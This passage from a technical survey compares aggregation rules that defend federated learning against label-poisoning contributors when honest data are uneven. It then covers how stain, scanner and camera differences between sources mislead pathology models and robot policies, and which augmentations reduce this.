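Changing the label moves the −1 to another class. The number multiplying a stays between −1 and 1 whatever the label, so the whole gradient is at most twice as long as a. Peng and colleagues measured A while training neural networks and found that it also stayed bounded.

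Differences between honest contributors can be just as large. If every honest contributor holds a single class that no other honest contributor has, ξ is of the same order as A. Even then, with ten classes, nine honest contributors and photographs of similar brightness, A can be about eight times ξ under the paper's formulas. The measured values were much closer together, and the argument for using the mean depends on that closeness.

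### What the bounds prove

Let δ be the fraction of contributors who are poisoned. A robust aggregator has constant ρ if its output's distance from the honest contributors' mean is always at most ρ times the largest distance of any honest contributor from that mean. When δ is under a third, no rule can guarantee a ρ below δ/(1 − 2δ). In the example, δ is 1/6, so the limit is 1/4. The largest honest distance is 8, so the limit corresponds to an error of 2, the same as the median's.

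The theorems track the squared length of the gradient of the honest contributors' average loss, averaged over training. It would be zero if the model sat at a point where no small change could reduce that loss. After many rounds, these amounts can remain:

- with a robust aggregator, at most a constant times ρ²ξ²;
- with the mean, at most the same constant times δ²A²;
- with any method that treats contributors alike, at least δ² × min(A², ξ²)/8 in the worst case.

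The proof of the third line constructs two situations in which the server receives the same information but different contributors are honest. The server produces the same model in both, so it must be wrong in at least one.

When A is at most of order ξ, the second and third lines match. The mean is then order-optimal, meaning no other rule can improve on its worst case by more than a constant factor. This holds for any fraction of poisoned contributors, whereas robust aggregators need at least an honest majority.

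The next table shows each rule's bound divided by the mean's bound, leaving out constants. FABA discards the updates farthest from the mean, and centred clipping shortens updates that are too far from a starting guess.

| Rule | Bound when A and ξ are similar | Relative to the mean, δ = 10% | Relative to the mean, δ = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | δ²ξ² | 1 | 1 |
| Trimmed mean | δ²ξ²/(1 − 2δ)² | 1.6 | 6.3 |
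| FABA | δ²ξ²/(1 − 3δ)² | 2.0 | 100 |
| Centred clipping | δξ² | 10 | 3.3 |

At 10%, the gap between the mean and the trimmed mean is too small for bounds that omit constants to show which is better. The full guarantee for the trimmed mean also contains a factor that grows with the number of contributors. This makes the trimmed mean look much worse, but the factor may reflect a weakness in the proof rather than in the rule. So the theory shows that no rule can beat the mean by much in this setting, but experiments are needed to tell whether the mean beats the other rules.

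### Results as contributors grow apart

Peng and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits with ten contributors, one of which poisoned some fraction of its data by replacing each label b with 9 − b. A parameter β controls how unevenly the classes are spread across contributors. At β = 5 the contributors are fairly similar, and at β = 0.01 most classes each belong almost entirely to one contributor. LFighter, a defense designed for label flipping, sorts the gradients into clusters and discards the one that looks poisoned.

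Each cell gives the accuracy with no labels flipped, then with all of the poisoned contributor's labels flipped.

| β | Mean | Centred clipping | FABA | LFighter | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.4% / 94.2% | 93.6% / 94.0% | 93.9% / 94.1% | 93.6% / 94.3% | 94.0% / 92.7% |
| 0.1 | 94.1% / 83.3% | 92.5% / 83.1% | 94.0% / 94.3% | 91.7% / 94.5% | 91.3% / 80.5% |
| 0.03 | 94.3% / 83.1% | 93.0% / 81.5% | 86.3% / 74.4% | 85.2% / 94.0% | 85.2% / 75.1% |
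| 0.01 | 94.6% / 85.1% | 91.6% / 82.8% | 86.8% / 77.3% | 86.8% / 81.6% | 80.1% / 72.6% |

The mean scores highest in the bottom row, even though the attack lowers its score by 9.5 points, compared with 7.5 for the trimmed mean and 5.2 for LFighter. It stays ahead because it also scored highest without the attack. Even with no poisoning, the trimmed mean had lost 14 points because it discards honest contributors' updates.

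In the middle rows, the mean can do much worse than FABA and LFighter, which beat it by about 11 points at β = 0.1 with every label flipped. LFighter did better with the attack than without it, presumably because it always discards a cluster, and without an attacker that cluster comes from honest contributors.

The mean came first in 21 of the 36 combinations of six β values and six flipping rates. At β = 5 it came first for one of the six flipping rates, and it gained one more at each smaller β until it came first for all six at β = 0.01. Many of the differences between the top methods are a fraction of a point, so their order means little.

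The other experiments used softmax regression on the digits and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. When the data was spread evenly across contributors, the mean was visibly worse than the robust rules on softmax regression and performed about as well as most of them on the networks. When every contributor held exactly one class, the mean was the best rule in both experiments, and it generally remained the best when two or three of the ten contributors were poisoned.

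In that last setting, if one contributor holds every photograph of a class and mislabels them all, nobody has a correct example, and no way of combining gradients could teach the model that class. The rules can then differ only in how well the model learns the other nine classes.

### Earlier attempts to make updates more alike

Researchers had noticed several years earlier that robust aggregators handle unusual contributors poorly. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) give an example in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* in which about half the contributors send +1 and the rest send −1. The mean is near 0, but the median has to be +1 or −1.

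One remedy is bucketing, in which the server shuffles the updates, divides them into small groups, averages each group and passes the averages to a robust aggregator. Suppose six contributors send +1 and five send −1, so the mean is 0.09 and the median is 1. If the server groups the updates in pairs, with one left over, the median of the group averages is 0 in about 87% of shuffles and 0.5 in the rest.

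Averaging within groups, however, lets a single attacker contaminate a whole group. With groups of s, the variance of the honest averages falls by a factor of s, but the fraction of contaminated inputs can be s times as large.

The experiments used handwritten digits split by class. One had no attackers, but some classes were much rarer than others. In another, five of 25 contributors carried out a "mimic" attack, all copying the updates of one honest contributor. Of the methods in the table, Krum picks the single update closest to its neighbours, and the geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates.

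| Rule | No attacker | No attacker, in pairs | Mimic attack | Mimic attack, in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 98.8% | 98.7% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 89.9% | 93.3% | 37.3% | 53.2% |
| Median | 80.4% | 95.6% | 64.3% | 78.6% |
| Geometric median | 82.6% | 97.3% | 78.9% | 91.2% |
| Centred clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% | 91.5% | 92.6% |

Bucketing helped the weaker rules a lot, but the plain mean still performed best under the mimic attack, in which attackers copy honest updates. No filter could have identified the copies as false, because each was identical to a real honest update. Label poisoners also send only plausible updates, so this result is consistent with the later work by Peng and colleagues.

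In *Fixing by Mixing*, Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023) object to the randomness of bucketing because an unlucky shuffle can leave the server worse off. They propose nearest-neighbour mixing, which has no shuffle. With n contributors and an assumed f attackers, the server replaces each update with the average of the n − f updates nearest to it, including the update itself, and then applies a robust aggregator.

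The following table shows accuracies with four attackers among 17 contributors and very uneven digit data. Each cell gives the accuracy of the rule alone, with bucketing, and with nearest-neighbour mixing.

| Rule | Label flipping | Worst of five attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | 12.8% / 56.2% / 93.1% | 10.2% / 36.1% / 70.1% |
| Median | 33.3% / 70.2% / 93.4% | 19.5% / 42.8% / 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 36.9% / 70.2% / 94.8% | 27.5% / 42.8% / 79.0% |
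| Geometric median | 93.9% / 96.2% / 94.2% | 57.9% / 39.8% / 75.3% |

These are big improvements, especially in the worst case. But each figure is the highest accuracy reached during training, which overstates the performance of a method whose accuracy later drops. The comparison also includes results for the plain mean only without attackers, where it scored 98.0%, so it can't show whether mixing beats the mean under label flipping.

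The theory doesn't explain the improvement either. Allouah and colleagues measure a rule's worst-case error with a coefficient κ and prove that, with f attackers among n contributors, mixing changes it to at most 8f/(n − f) × (κ + 1). This bound can be lower than κ only when fewer than one in nine contributors are attackers. With four attackers among 17 contributors, the multiplier is about 2.5, so the guarantee gets weaker even though the measured accuracy gets much better. For the trimmed mean, they suggest that an average-case analysis might capture what their worst-case analysis misses.

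Neither method restores the harbour's influence on the median in the six-gradient example. Bucketing in pairs leaves the median at 0 for every shuffle. Nearest-neighbour mixing turns the honest 10 into 2 and the other five gradients into −0.4, so the median becomes −0.4, slightly further from the honest mean than before. Mixing helps when honest contributors differ in many directions and their differences cancel out, but a single contributor with data that nobody else has still looks like an outlier.

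*ByzFL* (2025), a software library for testing such defences, includes nearest-neighbour mixing as an optional step before aggregation.

### How many attackers are too many

If attackers can send anything, a defense can usually tolerate up to half of the contributors being attackers. Beyond that, the server can't identify which group is honest. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023) proved in *Robust Distributed Learning* that this limit is lower when honest contributors differ.

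Their measure of difference has two parts. The average squared distance between honest gradients and their mean may be as large as

G² + B² × (squared length of the mean gradient).

G is the disagreement that remains when the model is already good for the honest group as a whole. B is how quickly disagreement grows as the model moves away from that point. A fixed limit like ξ corresponds to B = 0 and fails even for simple problems. For example, if one contributor's gradient is θ and another's is always 0, their disagreement grows without limit as θ grows.

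With this measure, no method can give any guarantee once the attackers' fraction reaches

1/(2 + B²).

The limit on the attackers' share of contributors is 1/2 for B = 0, 1/3 for B = 1 and 1/6 for B = 2. Below the limit, the unavoidable error is proportional to G² × f/(n − (2 + B²)f), where f is the number of attackers and n is the total number of contributors. For five attackers among 25 contributors, the fraction in this formula is 1/3 when B = 0 and 1 when B² = 2. When B² = 3, the denominator is zero and the attackers can make the error as large as they like.

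This doesn't contradict the mean's guarantee, which holds at every value of δ. The breakdown result applies to attackers who can do unlimited damage, whereas Peng and colleagues assume a limit. For a defender, though, large differences between honest contributors both reduce the number of hostile contributors that any rule can tolerate and make robust rules unattractive against attackers who only mislabel data.

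### Networks without a server

Contributors can also train without a server by exchanging models with their neighbours in a network. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) extend the analysis to this case in *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks*. Each contributor combines its neighbours' models with its own, using either a robust rule or a weighted mean.

The error of a robust rule now depends on δ_max, the largest fraction of poisoned members in any honest contributor's neighbourhood, counting the contributor itself. When A and ξ are similar, the remaining error is of order δ_max²ξ² for the best robust rule of a common type, and δ²ξ² for the weighted mean. The second formula doesn't depend on the shape of the network.

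The weighted mean has the advantage in three situations: when the poisoned fraction is lower in the whole network than in the worst neighbourhood, when honest contributors are cut off from one another, and when connections are sparse and neighbourhoods are heavily poisoned. Peng and colleagues tested one network of each kind, each with ten contributors, one of them poisoned, on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes.

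In the first network, δ was 1/10 and δ_max was 1/9, which gives the weighted mean an advantage of only about 1.2 in the formula. The weighted mean was among the best rules when the contributors held separate classes, but FABA and a similar filter did better when the classes were only mildly uneven. The second network was a line, with the poisoned contributor between two honest groups. With separate classes, the accuracy of most robust rules dropped sharply, and the weighted mean did best. The third network was a fan, with the poisoned contributor connected to everybody and δ_max at 1/3. The weighted mean again did best with separate classes, but some robust rules did better when the data was evenly spread.

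On the line, much depends on whether the attackers follow the procedure. A poisoned contributor that follows it passes on what it has learned from one honest group to the other, but a robust rule may cut that connection by rejecting the contributor's model. An attacker that stopped following the procedure could break the connection or send anything across it.

### Attacks outside the guarantee

Such an attacker could multiply its update by 1,000. *EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar attack, model replacement, in which a contributor scales up its update until it overwrites the shared model. The mean has no protection against this. A server could cap the length of each update, but it would then no longer be using the plain mean, and the cap might also shorten the harbour's honest gradient.

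Backdoors are a different problem because an attacker can plant one while still meeting the definition of label poisoning. FLIP does this by changing only labels, provided the contributor otherwise behaves normally. The theorem still applies, but like the guarantees for weighting contributors, it concerns ordinary data, which contain almost no triggers.

A backdoor that needs only a few changed labels moves the attacker's gradient only slightly, which keeps A small and even makes the bound look better. Karimireddy and colleagues consider only overall accuracy and describe backdoors as an open problem. In their review of data in federated learning, Nguyen and colleagues report that basic aggregation rules are very vulnerable to backdoors, even on handwritten digits, unless the server has clean data to check against.

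Averages can also hide damage to one class. If label flipping ruined accuracy on one of ten digits and didn't affect the others, overall accuracy would drop by about ten points, but the model would be useless to someone who mostly needed that digit.

### Recent defences for uneven data

In *Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening* (Shrestha and Joshi, 2026), the server has 1,000 correctly labelled digits. It applies each update separately and records the change in the model's accuracy on them. It compares each change with the median for that round, because an honest but unusual update may well lower accuracy when applied alone. It rejects updates that do far worse than the median, or that differ too much from the others in direction or length. It combines the rest with a trimmed mean, weighted by a trust score that each contributor builds up over time.

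Ten of the 50 contributors changed every label to the next digit. Training ran for 100 rounds, with ten contributors taking part in each. The accuracies are averages over five runs.

| Method | Moderately uneven data | Very uneven data |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 72.8% ± 32.8 | 79.6% ± 17.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 77.5% ± 28.3 | 89.4% ± 10.4 |
| Weighting by the current round's score | 98.4% | 96.5% |
| Weighting by trust | 98.4% | 96.4% |
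| Trust and screening | 98.4% | 95.3% |

The plain mean comes last in both columns, which is hard to reconcile with the advice to use it when data are very uneven. This could be because Peng and colleagues had one poisoned contributor in every round, whereas here the number varied by chance. Four or more of the ten participants would be attackers in about 10% of rounds, and five or more in about 2%. One such round near the end could ruin the final score, which fits the very large spread between runs.

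Contributors here also trained on all their data before sending an update, taking about 37 steps on average, instead of sending a single gradient. A poisoned update can therefore drift much further than the theorem assumes. Many real federated systems also take many steps between updates, so the guarantee for the mean may cover fewer of them than it seems to.

Screening itself added little. On the moderately uneven data, it rejected 96% of poisoned updates and 10% of honest ones. On the very uneven data, it rejected 89% and 23%, and giving low-scoring updates less weight was about a point more accurate than rejecting them. Most of the benefit seems to come from the 1,000 trusted digits, and a defender without them couldn't calculate the scores. Shrestha and Joshi did not test backdoors, and a backdoor that leaves accuracy on clean digits unchanged would probably pass this part of the check.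 They also tested only handwritten digits, a practice that Nguyen and colleagues warn can make a method look more general than it is.

*GShield* (Sameera, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2025) needs no trusted data but assumes that nobody attacks during the opening rounds. The server uses those rounds to learn what honest gradients look like, and later rejects updates that don't fit. Sameera and colleagues report that this raises accuracy on the attacked class by 43% to 65% in tests on image and tabular data. But an attacker present from the start could distort what the server learns. The server also learns from the largest dense cluster of gradients, so an unusual honest contributor might be excluded before any attack begins.

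Zhang and colleagues' method, EnCAgg, is designed to defend against attackers who may send arbitrary updates and who behave honestly in some rounds to gain trust. The server must know that at least two contributors are honest. It reduces each gradient to the two directions in which the gradients vary most, then uses the distance between two trusted contributors to decide how close others must be to count as part of the same group. It then generates artificial gradients at the edge of the honest group so that scattered honest contributors can join it.

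Zhang and colleagues report better results than earlier defences on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and news recommendation, with both few and many attackers. The method relies on their observation that malicious gradients usually differ from honest ones more than honest ones differ from each other. This can fail when data is very uneven across contributors, and the two directions of greatest variation would then mostly separate honest contributors from one another. A mimic attacker would go undetected either way, because it copies an honest update.

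## Differences without an attacker: hospital slides and robot recordings

Several of the defences so far did most of their damage to honest contributors with unusual data, such as the owner of the old camera. Unusual data can also mislead a model when no contributor is hostile. Researchers have studied this closely in microscope slides from different hospitals and in robot recordings from different laboratories. During training, the most successful remedies vary the features that differ between contributors but don't matter to the task. This closes much of the performance gap between familiar and unfamiliar sources, but would probably leave most planted triggers intact.

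### Tissue from five hospitals

Camelyon17 is a collection of lymph-node slides from breast cancer patients at five Dutch hospitals. *WILDS* (2020), a set of benchmarks for testing models on new sources of data, divides ten slides from each hospital into 455,954 patches of 96 by 96 pixels. The model has to predict whether the central part of each patch contains tumour, which is true of half the patches. Three hospitals provide the data for training, a fourth for tuning, and the fifth for the final test.

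*Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) reports that a standard network was 96.6% accurate on held-out patches from the three training hospitals, but 78.7% and 67.3% accurate on patches from the two other hospitals. Guessing would be 50% accurate.

Differences between hospitals may not explain all of that gap. According to *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), the held-back patches come from the same 30 slides as the training patches, so the 96.6% was measured on patients who are also in the training data. The model would probably do worse on new patients from the same three hospitals. The final test has 85,054 patches, but they come from only ten slides.

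Results also vary a lot between runs. In *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of network 20 times and got an average of 65.2% on the fifth hospital, with a standard error of 2.6 points. That implies a standard deviation of about 12 points between runs, so a single run is weak evidence for or against any defence.

### How a stain becomes a sign of disease

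Thin slices of tissue are almost transparent, so laboratories dye them. Haematoxylin turns cell nuclei blue-purple and eosin turns most of the rest pink. The exact shades depend on the laboratory's recipe, and the scanner also affects the image's colour and sharpness.

When hospitals treat different patients, a model can score well in training by learning those shades. Suppose a cancer centre supplies 1,000 patches, 900 of them with tumour, and a small hospital supplies 1,000 with only 100. A model that answers "tumour" for every patch with the cancer centre's stain and "no tumour" for the rest will be right 90% of the time without learning anything about tumours. At a third hospital where half of the patches contain tumour, it will be right half of the time.

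BIFOLD, a research institute in Berlin, describes a model that confidently labelled a malignant patch "normal" because it came from a hospital that the model associated with healthy tissue. The structure of The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection from more than 140 institutions, makes this problem worse. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) points out that each source code in the atlas stands for one institution and one type of cancer, so a model that can recognise the code can infer the diagnosis from it.

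The Camelyon17 benchmark avoids the simplest version of this shortcut because every hospital's patches are half tumour and half normal. But Gao and colleagues plotted the colours of the training patches and found that a model could still use a threshold between the average colours of tumour and normal tissue to help tell them apart. That threshold is in the wrong place for a hospital with a different stain.

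### Making the stains alike or making them vary

Stain normalisation, a form of harmonisation, estimates how much of each dye a slide took up and rescales the amounts to match a reference slide. Every new slide needs the same treatment before the model processes it. Stain augmentation instead changes the amounts at random during training so that the model cannot rely on any particular shade, which means new slides need no treatment.

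The version that Gao and colleagues used, stain colour jitter, relies on the way dye absorbs light. Each extra layer of dye absorbs the same fraction of the light that reaches it, so the logarithm of a pixel's brightness gives the amount of dye. Let x be the pixel's three colour values and M a fixed matrix that describes the colour of each dye. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents the logarithm of zero, the amounts are

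S = −log(x) M⁻¹.

The method then draws α at random between 1 − σ and 1 + σ, draws β between −σ and σ, and rebuilds the pixel as

x′ = exp(−(αS + β)M).

Gao and colleagues tried values of σ from 0.05 to 0.1. At σ = 0.1, a pixel with 0.80 units of haematoxylin might have 0.93 in one training pass (α = 1.1, β = 0.05) and 0.67 in another (α = 0.9, β = −0.05). The cell shapes and the label stay the same.

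Normalisation can remove real information when hospitals have different patients. Suppose two hospitals use identical stains, and tumour patches average 0.6 units of haematoxylin while normal patches average 0.4. If 80% of one hospital's patches contain tumour and 20% of the other's do, the hospitals' averages are 0.56 and 0.44. Shifting both to 0.50 puts the first hospital's tumours at 0.54 and the second hospital's normal tissue at 0.46. The gap between these two groups has shrunk from 0.20 to 0.08, even though the staining was the same. Better methods estimate the dye more carefully, but a difference between hospitals could still come from either the staining or the patients.

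Jitter does not need such an estimate, but a hospital whose stain lies far outside the jitter range may still confuse the model, whereas normalisation might make its slides look more like the others. *Contrastive fine-tuning* adds that both methods can suppress colours that matter for diagnosis, and that neither explicitly handles differences in scanner optics, resolution or compression.

### What to randomise

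Gao and colleagues explain why some augmentations help at new hospitals and others don't. They sort features by whether they bear on the label and whether they vary between sources.

| | Similar at every source | Varies between sources |
|---|---|---|
| Bears on the label | Cell shapes typical of any tumour | Tumour features linked to the stage of the cancer |
| Does not bear on the label | Orientation of the patch | Stain colour |

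Cancer stage is in the right-hand column because hospitals see different patients. Most patients at two of the three training hospitals had earlier-stage cancer, while nearly half of those at the third had later-stage cancer. Stage affects how the tumour looks, so a model that ignored everything that differs between hospitals would lose useful information.

Generic augmentations, such as flips, change features like orientation. Other augmentations are designed to make sources indistinguishable by randomising everything in the right-hand column, including the useful features. Gao and colleagues recommend randomising only stain colour and similar features, which they call targeted augmentation.

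They prove the advantage for a linear model with D sources and p features that vary between sources. Let R be the extra error at new sources for a model that ignores all p features. With unlimited data from each source, the expected extra error is

- at least R(1 − D/p) with no augmentation or a generic one, when D is less than p;
- exactly R when the augmentation randomises all p features;
- at most an amount that shrinks roughly as (log D)/D with targeted augmentation, once D is large enough.

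The first line means that more slides from the same hospitals do not solve the problem. With only three hospitals, each stain goes with a particular mix of stages, and the model can predict the stage from the stain however many patches it trains on. In the simulations, 5 of the varying features were useful and 500 were not. For three sources, the formula then gives an error of 0.994R, almost as much as ignoring every varying feature would.

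With the settings used in the simulations, the proof guarantees an advantage for targeted augmentation only between 240 and 311 sources, far more than Camelyon17 has. The simulated advantage extended well beyond that range, but with three hospitals, the evidence for stain jitter comes from experiments rather than the proof.

### Stain jitter against generic augmentation

These are the average accuracies from 20 runs on Camelyon17, with standard errors for the unseen hospital. RandAugment applies random changes to colour, geometry and contrast. LISA applies mixup or CutMix to patches that share a label but come from different hospitals.

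| Method | Training hospitals | Unseen hospital |
|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 89.3% | 65.2% ± 2.6 |
| CutMix | 84.7% | 60.9% ± 2.2 |
| Mixup | 86.9% | 69.4% ± 2.1 |
| LISA | 91.0% | 73.6% ± 1.4 |
| RandAugment | 94.9% | 75.3% ± 1.7 |
| Stain colour jitter | 96.7% | 90.5% ± 0.9 |

Stain jitter beat the best generic method by 15 points and made the results much more consistent. Three methods that use the hospital labels to push the model towards features common to every hospital scored between 62% and 65%, no better than ordinary training.

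Gao and colleagues suggest that mixup and CutMix can do harm by mixing up the shapes of cells. The Camelyon17 figures are too noisy to confirm this. Mixup was about 4 points above ordinary training and CutMix about 4 points below it, but the standard errors are large enough that either difference could be due to chance.

The comparison did not include stain normalisation. It used labelled patches from the fourth hospital to tune each method and decide when to stop training. Someone with data from only three hospitals could not have done this and might have got worse results from every method.

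Two other datasets test whether keeping the useful differences matters. One contains photographs from fixed wildlife cameras, with 243 cameras in the training set. The trees behind an animal don't help identify it, but the habitat does, because a camera in Guatemala will not photograph a wild African elephant. Gao and colleagues cut out the animals and pasted them onto other backgrounds. The second dataset contains bird calls from different microphones, and the researchers pasted these calls into other recordings. The scores are macro F1, which gives rare and common species equal weight.

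| Pasting method | Wildlife, unseen cameras | Birds, unseen microphones |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.2 | 27.8 |
| Onto any background | 34.7 | 33.7 |
| Only onto backgrounds that suit the species or region | 36.5 | 37.8 |

For photographs, most of the gain came from changing the background at all, and choosing a suitable one added only 1.8 points. For bird calls, choosing recordings from the same region added 4.1 points. Both results support the argument, but they also show how well a designer must understand the contributors' data to create such an augmentation.

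Large pretrained models reduce the problem. When Gao and colleagues started from CLIP, a model trained on a huge collection of images and captions, accuracy at the unseen hospital was 96.0% without augmentation and 97.1% with stain jitter. The better starting model raised accuracy far more than the jitter did, although the jitter still removed about a quarter of the remaining errors.

### Whether pathology models still recognise the hospital

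Many developers of pathology tools now start from foundation models, which are trained on millions of unlabeled tissue images. The foundation model turns each patch into a list of numbers, and a smaller model makes a diagnosis from those numbers. Training on such broad data has not removed the hospital's signature.

de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten models on 2,000 patches from five hospitals and five cancer types. For each patch, they found the 50 others with the most similar numbers. They then divided the count of neighbours with the same cancer type by the count from the same hospital. Only one model, Virchow2, scored above 1, with 1.2.

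The model Phikon-v2 scored 0.74. A simple classifier could use the numbers it produces to identify the hospital 99.3% of the time, but the cancer type only 83.0% of the time. When Phikon-v2 led to a wrong diagnosis, the nearest patches of the wrong type came from the same hospital in over 95% of cases, compared with the 20% expected if hospitals made no difference.

A newer benchmark, PathoROB, covers 34 medical centres and uses a different score:

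robustness index = SO / (SO + OS).

SO counts neighbours of the same class from other hospitals, and OS counts neighbours of other classes from the same hospital. Suppose 30 of a patch's 50 neighbours match it in both class and hospital, 12 match only in class and 8 match only in hospital. The older score is (30 + 12)/(30 + 8), or 1.1, and the new index is 12/(12 + 8), or 0.6. The new index leaves out the 30 neighbours that match in both because they don't show whether class or hospital matters more.

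BIFOLD, which developed PathoROB with the company Aignostics and others, announced results for 20 models in June 2026. The hospital could be identified from the models' numbers with 88% to 98% accuracy, and every model had some robustness problem. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports index values from 0.463 to 0.877, with models trained on more data tending to score higher. It also reports that combining stain normalisation with a statistical correction of the models' numbers did not eliminate the drop in performance between hospitals.

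One reason could be the scanners. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) looked at how Phikon-v2 arranges patches from the five Camelyon hospitals. Three hospitals that used the same scanner formed a single cluster, and the other two, each with its own scanner, formed separate ones. If staining were the main difference, the three should have separated as well. *WILDS* cites earlier work that attributes most of the variation to staining, so whether scanners or staining matter more may depend on the model.

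### Learning from the same tissue under different stains

Further training of the foundation model itself has reduced the problem most. *Contrastive fine-tuning* uses a public dataset of neighbouring slices from the same block of tissue, stained in 13 ways and each scanned with seven scanners. This gives 91 images of almost the same tissue, one for each combination of stain and scanner. The method trains on 50 of these combinations.

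At each step, the model sees 900 places in the tissue under one combination of stain and scanner, and the same 900 places under another. For each patch i in the first set, it has to find the matching patch in the second. In simplified form, the loss is

−log [ exp(sᵢᵢ/0.07) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/0.07) ],

where sᵢⱼ is the similarity between patch i in the first set and patch j in the second. If the correct match has a similarity of 0.9 and the other 899 patches have 0.5, the model gives the correct match a probability of only 25%. Lowering the others to 0.3 raises it to 85%. All 900 candidates have the same stain and scanner, so colour cannot reveal which one is correct, and the model has to rely on the tissue.

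This resembles targeted augmentation, but the variation comes from real laboratories and scanners instead of a formula. It also covers scanner differences that jitter leaves out.

The next table compares the average PathoROB index before and after fine-tuning for the five models that both papers tested.

| Model | Before | After, Filiot and colleagues | After, *Contrastive fine-tuning* |
|---|---|---|---|
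| Phikon-v2 | 0.469 | 0.806 | 0.836 |
| UNI2-h | 0.757 | 0.908 | 0.907 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.759 | 0.924 | 0.908 |
| H-Optimus-0 | 0.811 | 0.917 | 0.906 |
| Virchow2 | 0.858 | 0.918 | 0.909 |

The close agreement is encouraging because two different teams did the work. Filiot and colleagues work mainly at a company, Waiv. *Contrastive fine-tuning* notes that their paper had not described the training method as of September 2026, so other researchers could not repeat it. *Contrastive fine-tuning* published its code, but it used PathoROB scores to choose which version of each model to keep, so its final scores on that benchmark are likely somewhat too high.

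A separate test also found an improvement. Each model had to find the matching patch among 256, using stains or scanners absent from its training. Across scanners, the success rate rose from 75–98%, depending on the model, to over 99%. Across stains, it rose from 56–83% to 88–93%. The tissue was the same as in training, so this tests new laboratories but not new patients.

Some models improved much less. Filiot and colleagues raised the original Phikon's index on the Camelyon data from 0.011 to only 0.244. At that level, neighbours from the same hospital but the wrong class still outnumbered those from other hospitals with the right class by three to one. Even an index of 0.9 does not prove that the hospital's signature is gone. The model may still encode it in a way that rarely changes which patches are nearest, and a classifier trained on data with an uneven case mix could still use it.

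### Robot recordings from many laboratories

Robot recordings pose a similar problem. *Open X-Embodiment* (2023) pools over a million recordings of 22 types of robot from a collaboration of 21 institutions. Each recording contains camera images, an instruction such as "put the spoon on the towel", and the movements that carried it out. Developers use the pool to train policies, which are models that turn images and instructions into movements.

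*Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) analysed 27 of the datasets in the pool and found that only 165 of their 182,158 tasks appear in more than one dataset. Each laboratory has its own table, camera position and set of tasks, and most datasets contain fewer than ten tasks.

A policy trained on such data can work out the task from the scene and ignore the instruction, much as a pathology model can diagnose a patch from its stain. Xing and colleagues told three policies in a simulator to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one of the pooled datasets. All three repeatedly tried to pick up a can of Coke instead, a task found only in another dataset.

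They measure the problem with mutual information, the number of bits that one feature reveals about another. Let u be the task and v the camera view. For two datasets of equal size with no tasks or views in common, the normalised mutual information is

2I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v)) = 4/(C + 4),

where H is entropy, a measure of variety in bits, and C is the total entropy of tasks and views within the two datasets. If each dataset has one task and one view, C is 0 and the result is 1, so the view gives away the task completely. If each has four equally common tasks and four equally common views, C is 8 and the result is a third.

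In the second case, the view still reveals which dataset the recording came from. This is one bit of information, enough to narrow eight tasks down to four. More variety within each laboratory therefore makes the shortcut less useful but does not remove it.

Sharing tasks and views between the datasets should remove the correlation, but a few shared recordings are not enough. Xing and colleagues' second formula, meant for datasets that overlap, underestimates the correlation because it counts whether a task or view appears in both datasets but not how often. Suppose one laboratory films 99% of its recordings from the left and uses a banana in 99% of them, while another films 99% from the right and uses a watermelon in 99%. Both laboratories have recorded every task and view, so the formula gives a correlation of zero. But 98% of the recordings from the left show the banana task, and the true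 value is 0.86.

### Experiments with separated tasks and cameras

To test the idea, Xing and colleagues used a simulated arm that moves a bowl onto a plate from one of ten starting places. They split the tasks into two datasets and filmed each from its own range of camera angles. They then tested the trained policies with the two camera ranges swapped, so a policy that relied on the camera angle would reach for the wrong place.

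Xing and colleagues found that widening the range of angles within each dataset, or bringing the two ranges closer together, reduced this mistake in all three policies they tested. The policies first stopped making the mistake and only later learned to do the right task. The angles were chosen to show this change in behaviour, so the experiments demonstrate the effect but do not measure how common it is in practice.

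More variety can also make things worse. When the number of camera views rose from two to ten but each task had its own view, one policy's success rate fell to zero, because the view had become an even better clue to the task. A similar problem arose by accident in one of the real datasets, where people moved things in the background over time while the robot went through its tasks.

They repeated the test on a real arm with π₀, a large pretrained policy. Twenty demonstrations, filmed from the left, showed the arm putting a tissue bag on a plate. Another 20, filmed from the right, showed it doing the same with a snack bag. Both bags were on the table every time. The test again swapped the pairings of bag and camera position.

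| Training data | Success on swapped pairings | Shortcut score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| The two original sets | 20% | 0.6 |
| With a third object filmed from both sides | 75% | 0 |
| With artificial images from the other camera's position | 55% | 0.15 |

Evaluators watched the videos to assign the shortcut score, where 1 means that the robot clearly did the task it associated with the camera. The third object linked the sets. Nobody recorded the two original tasks from the missing sides, but the policy learned from the third object that an instruction means the same thing from either camera.

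The artificial images need no new recordings. An image generator redraws each scene as the other camera would have seen it, while the robot's movements stay the same. This is a targeted augmentation because it changes the camera position but keeps the objects and the task.

Each success rate comes from only 20 trials, ten for each of the two swapped pairings. The successes numbered 4, 15 and 11. The gap between 15 and 11 could easily be chance, so the results don't establish that new recordings work better than artificial images. Even the improvement from 4 to 11 is only just large enough to be convincing.

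Xing and colleagues also tried swapping the objects. Software cut a banana out of one laboratory's scene, filled in the background and pasted a watermelon in the same place, so that the recorded movement still made sense. This reduced the shortcut in simulation and on the real arm. They did not test any of these augmentations on all of Open X-Embodiment, where the amount of computing needed and flaws in the generated images could be serious problems.

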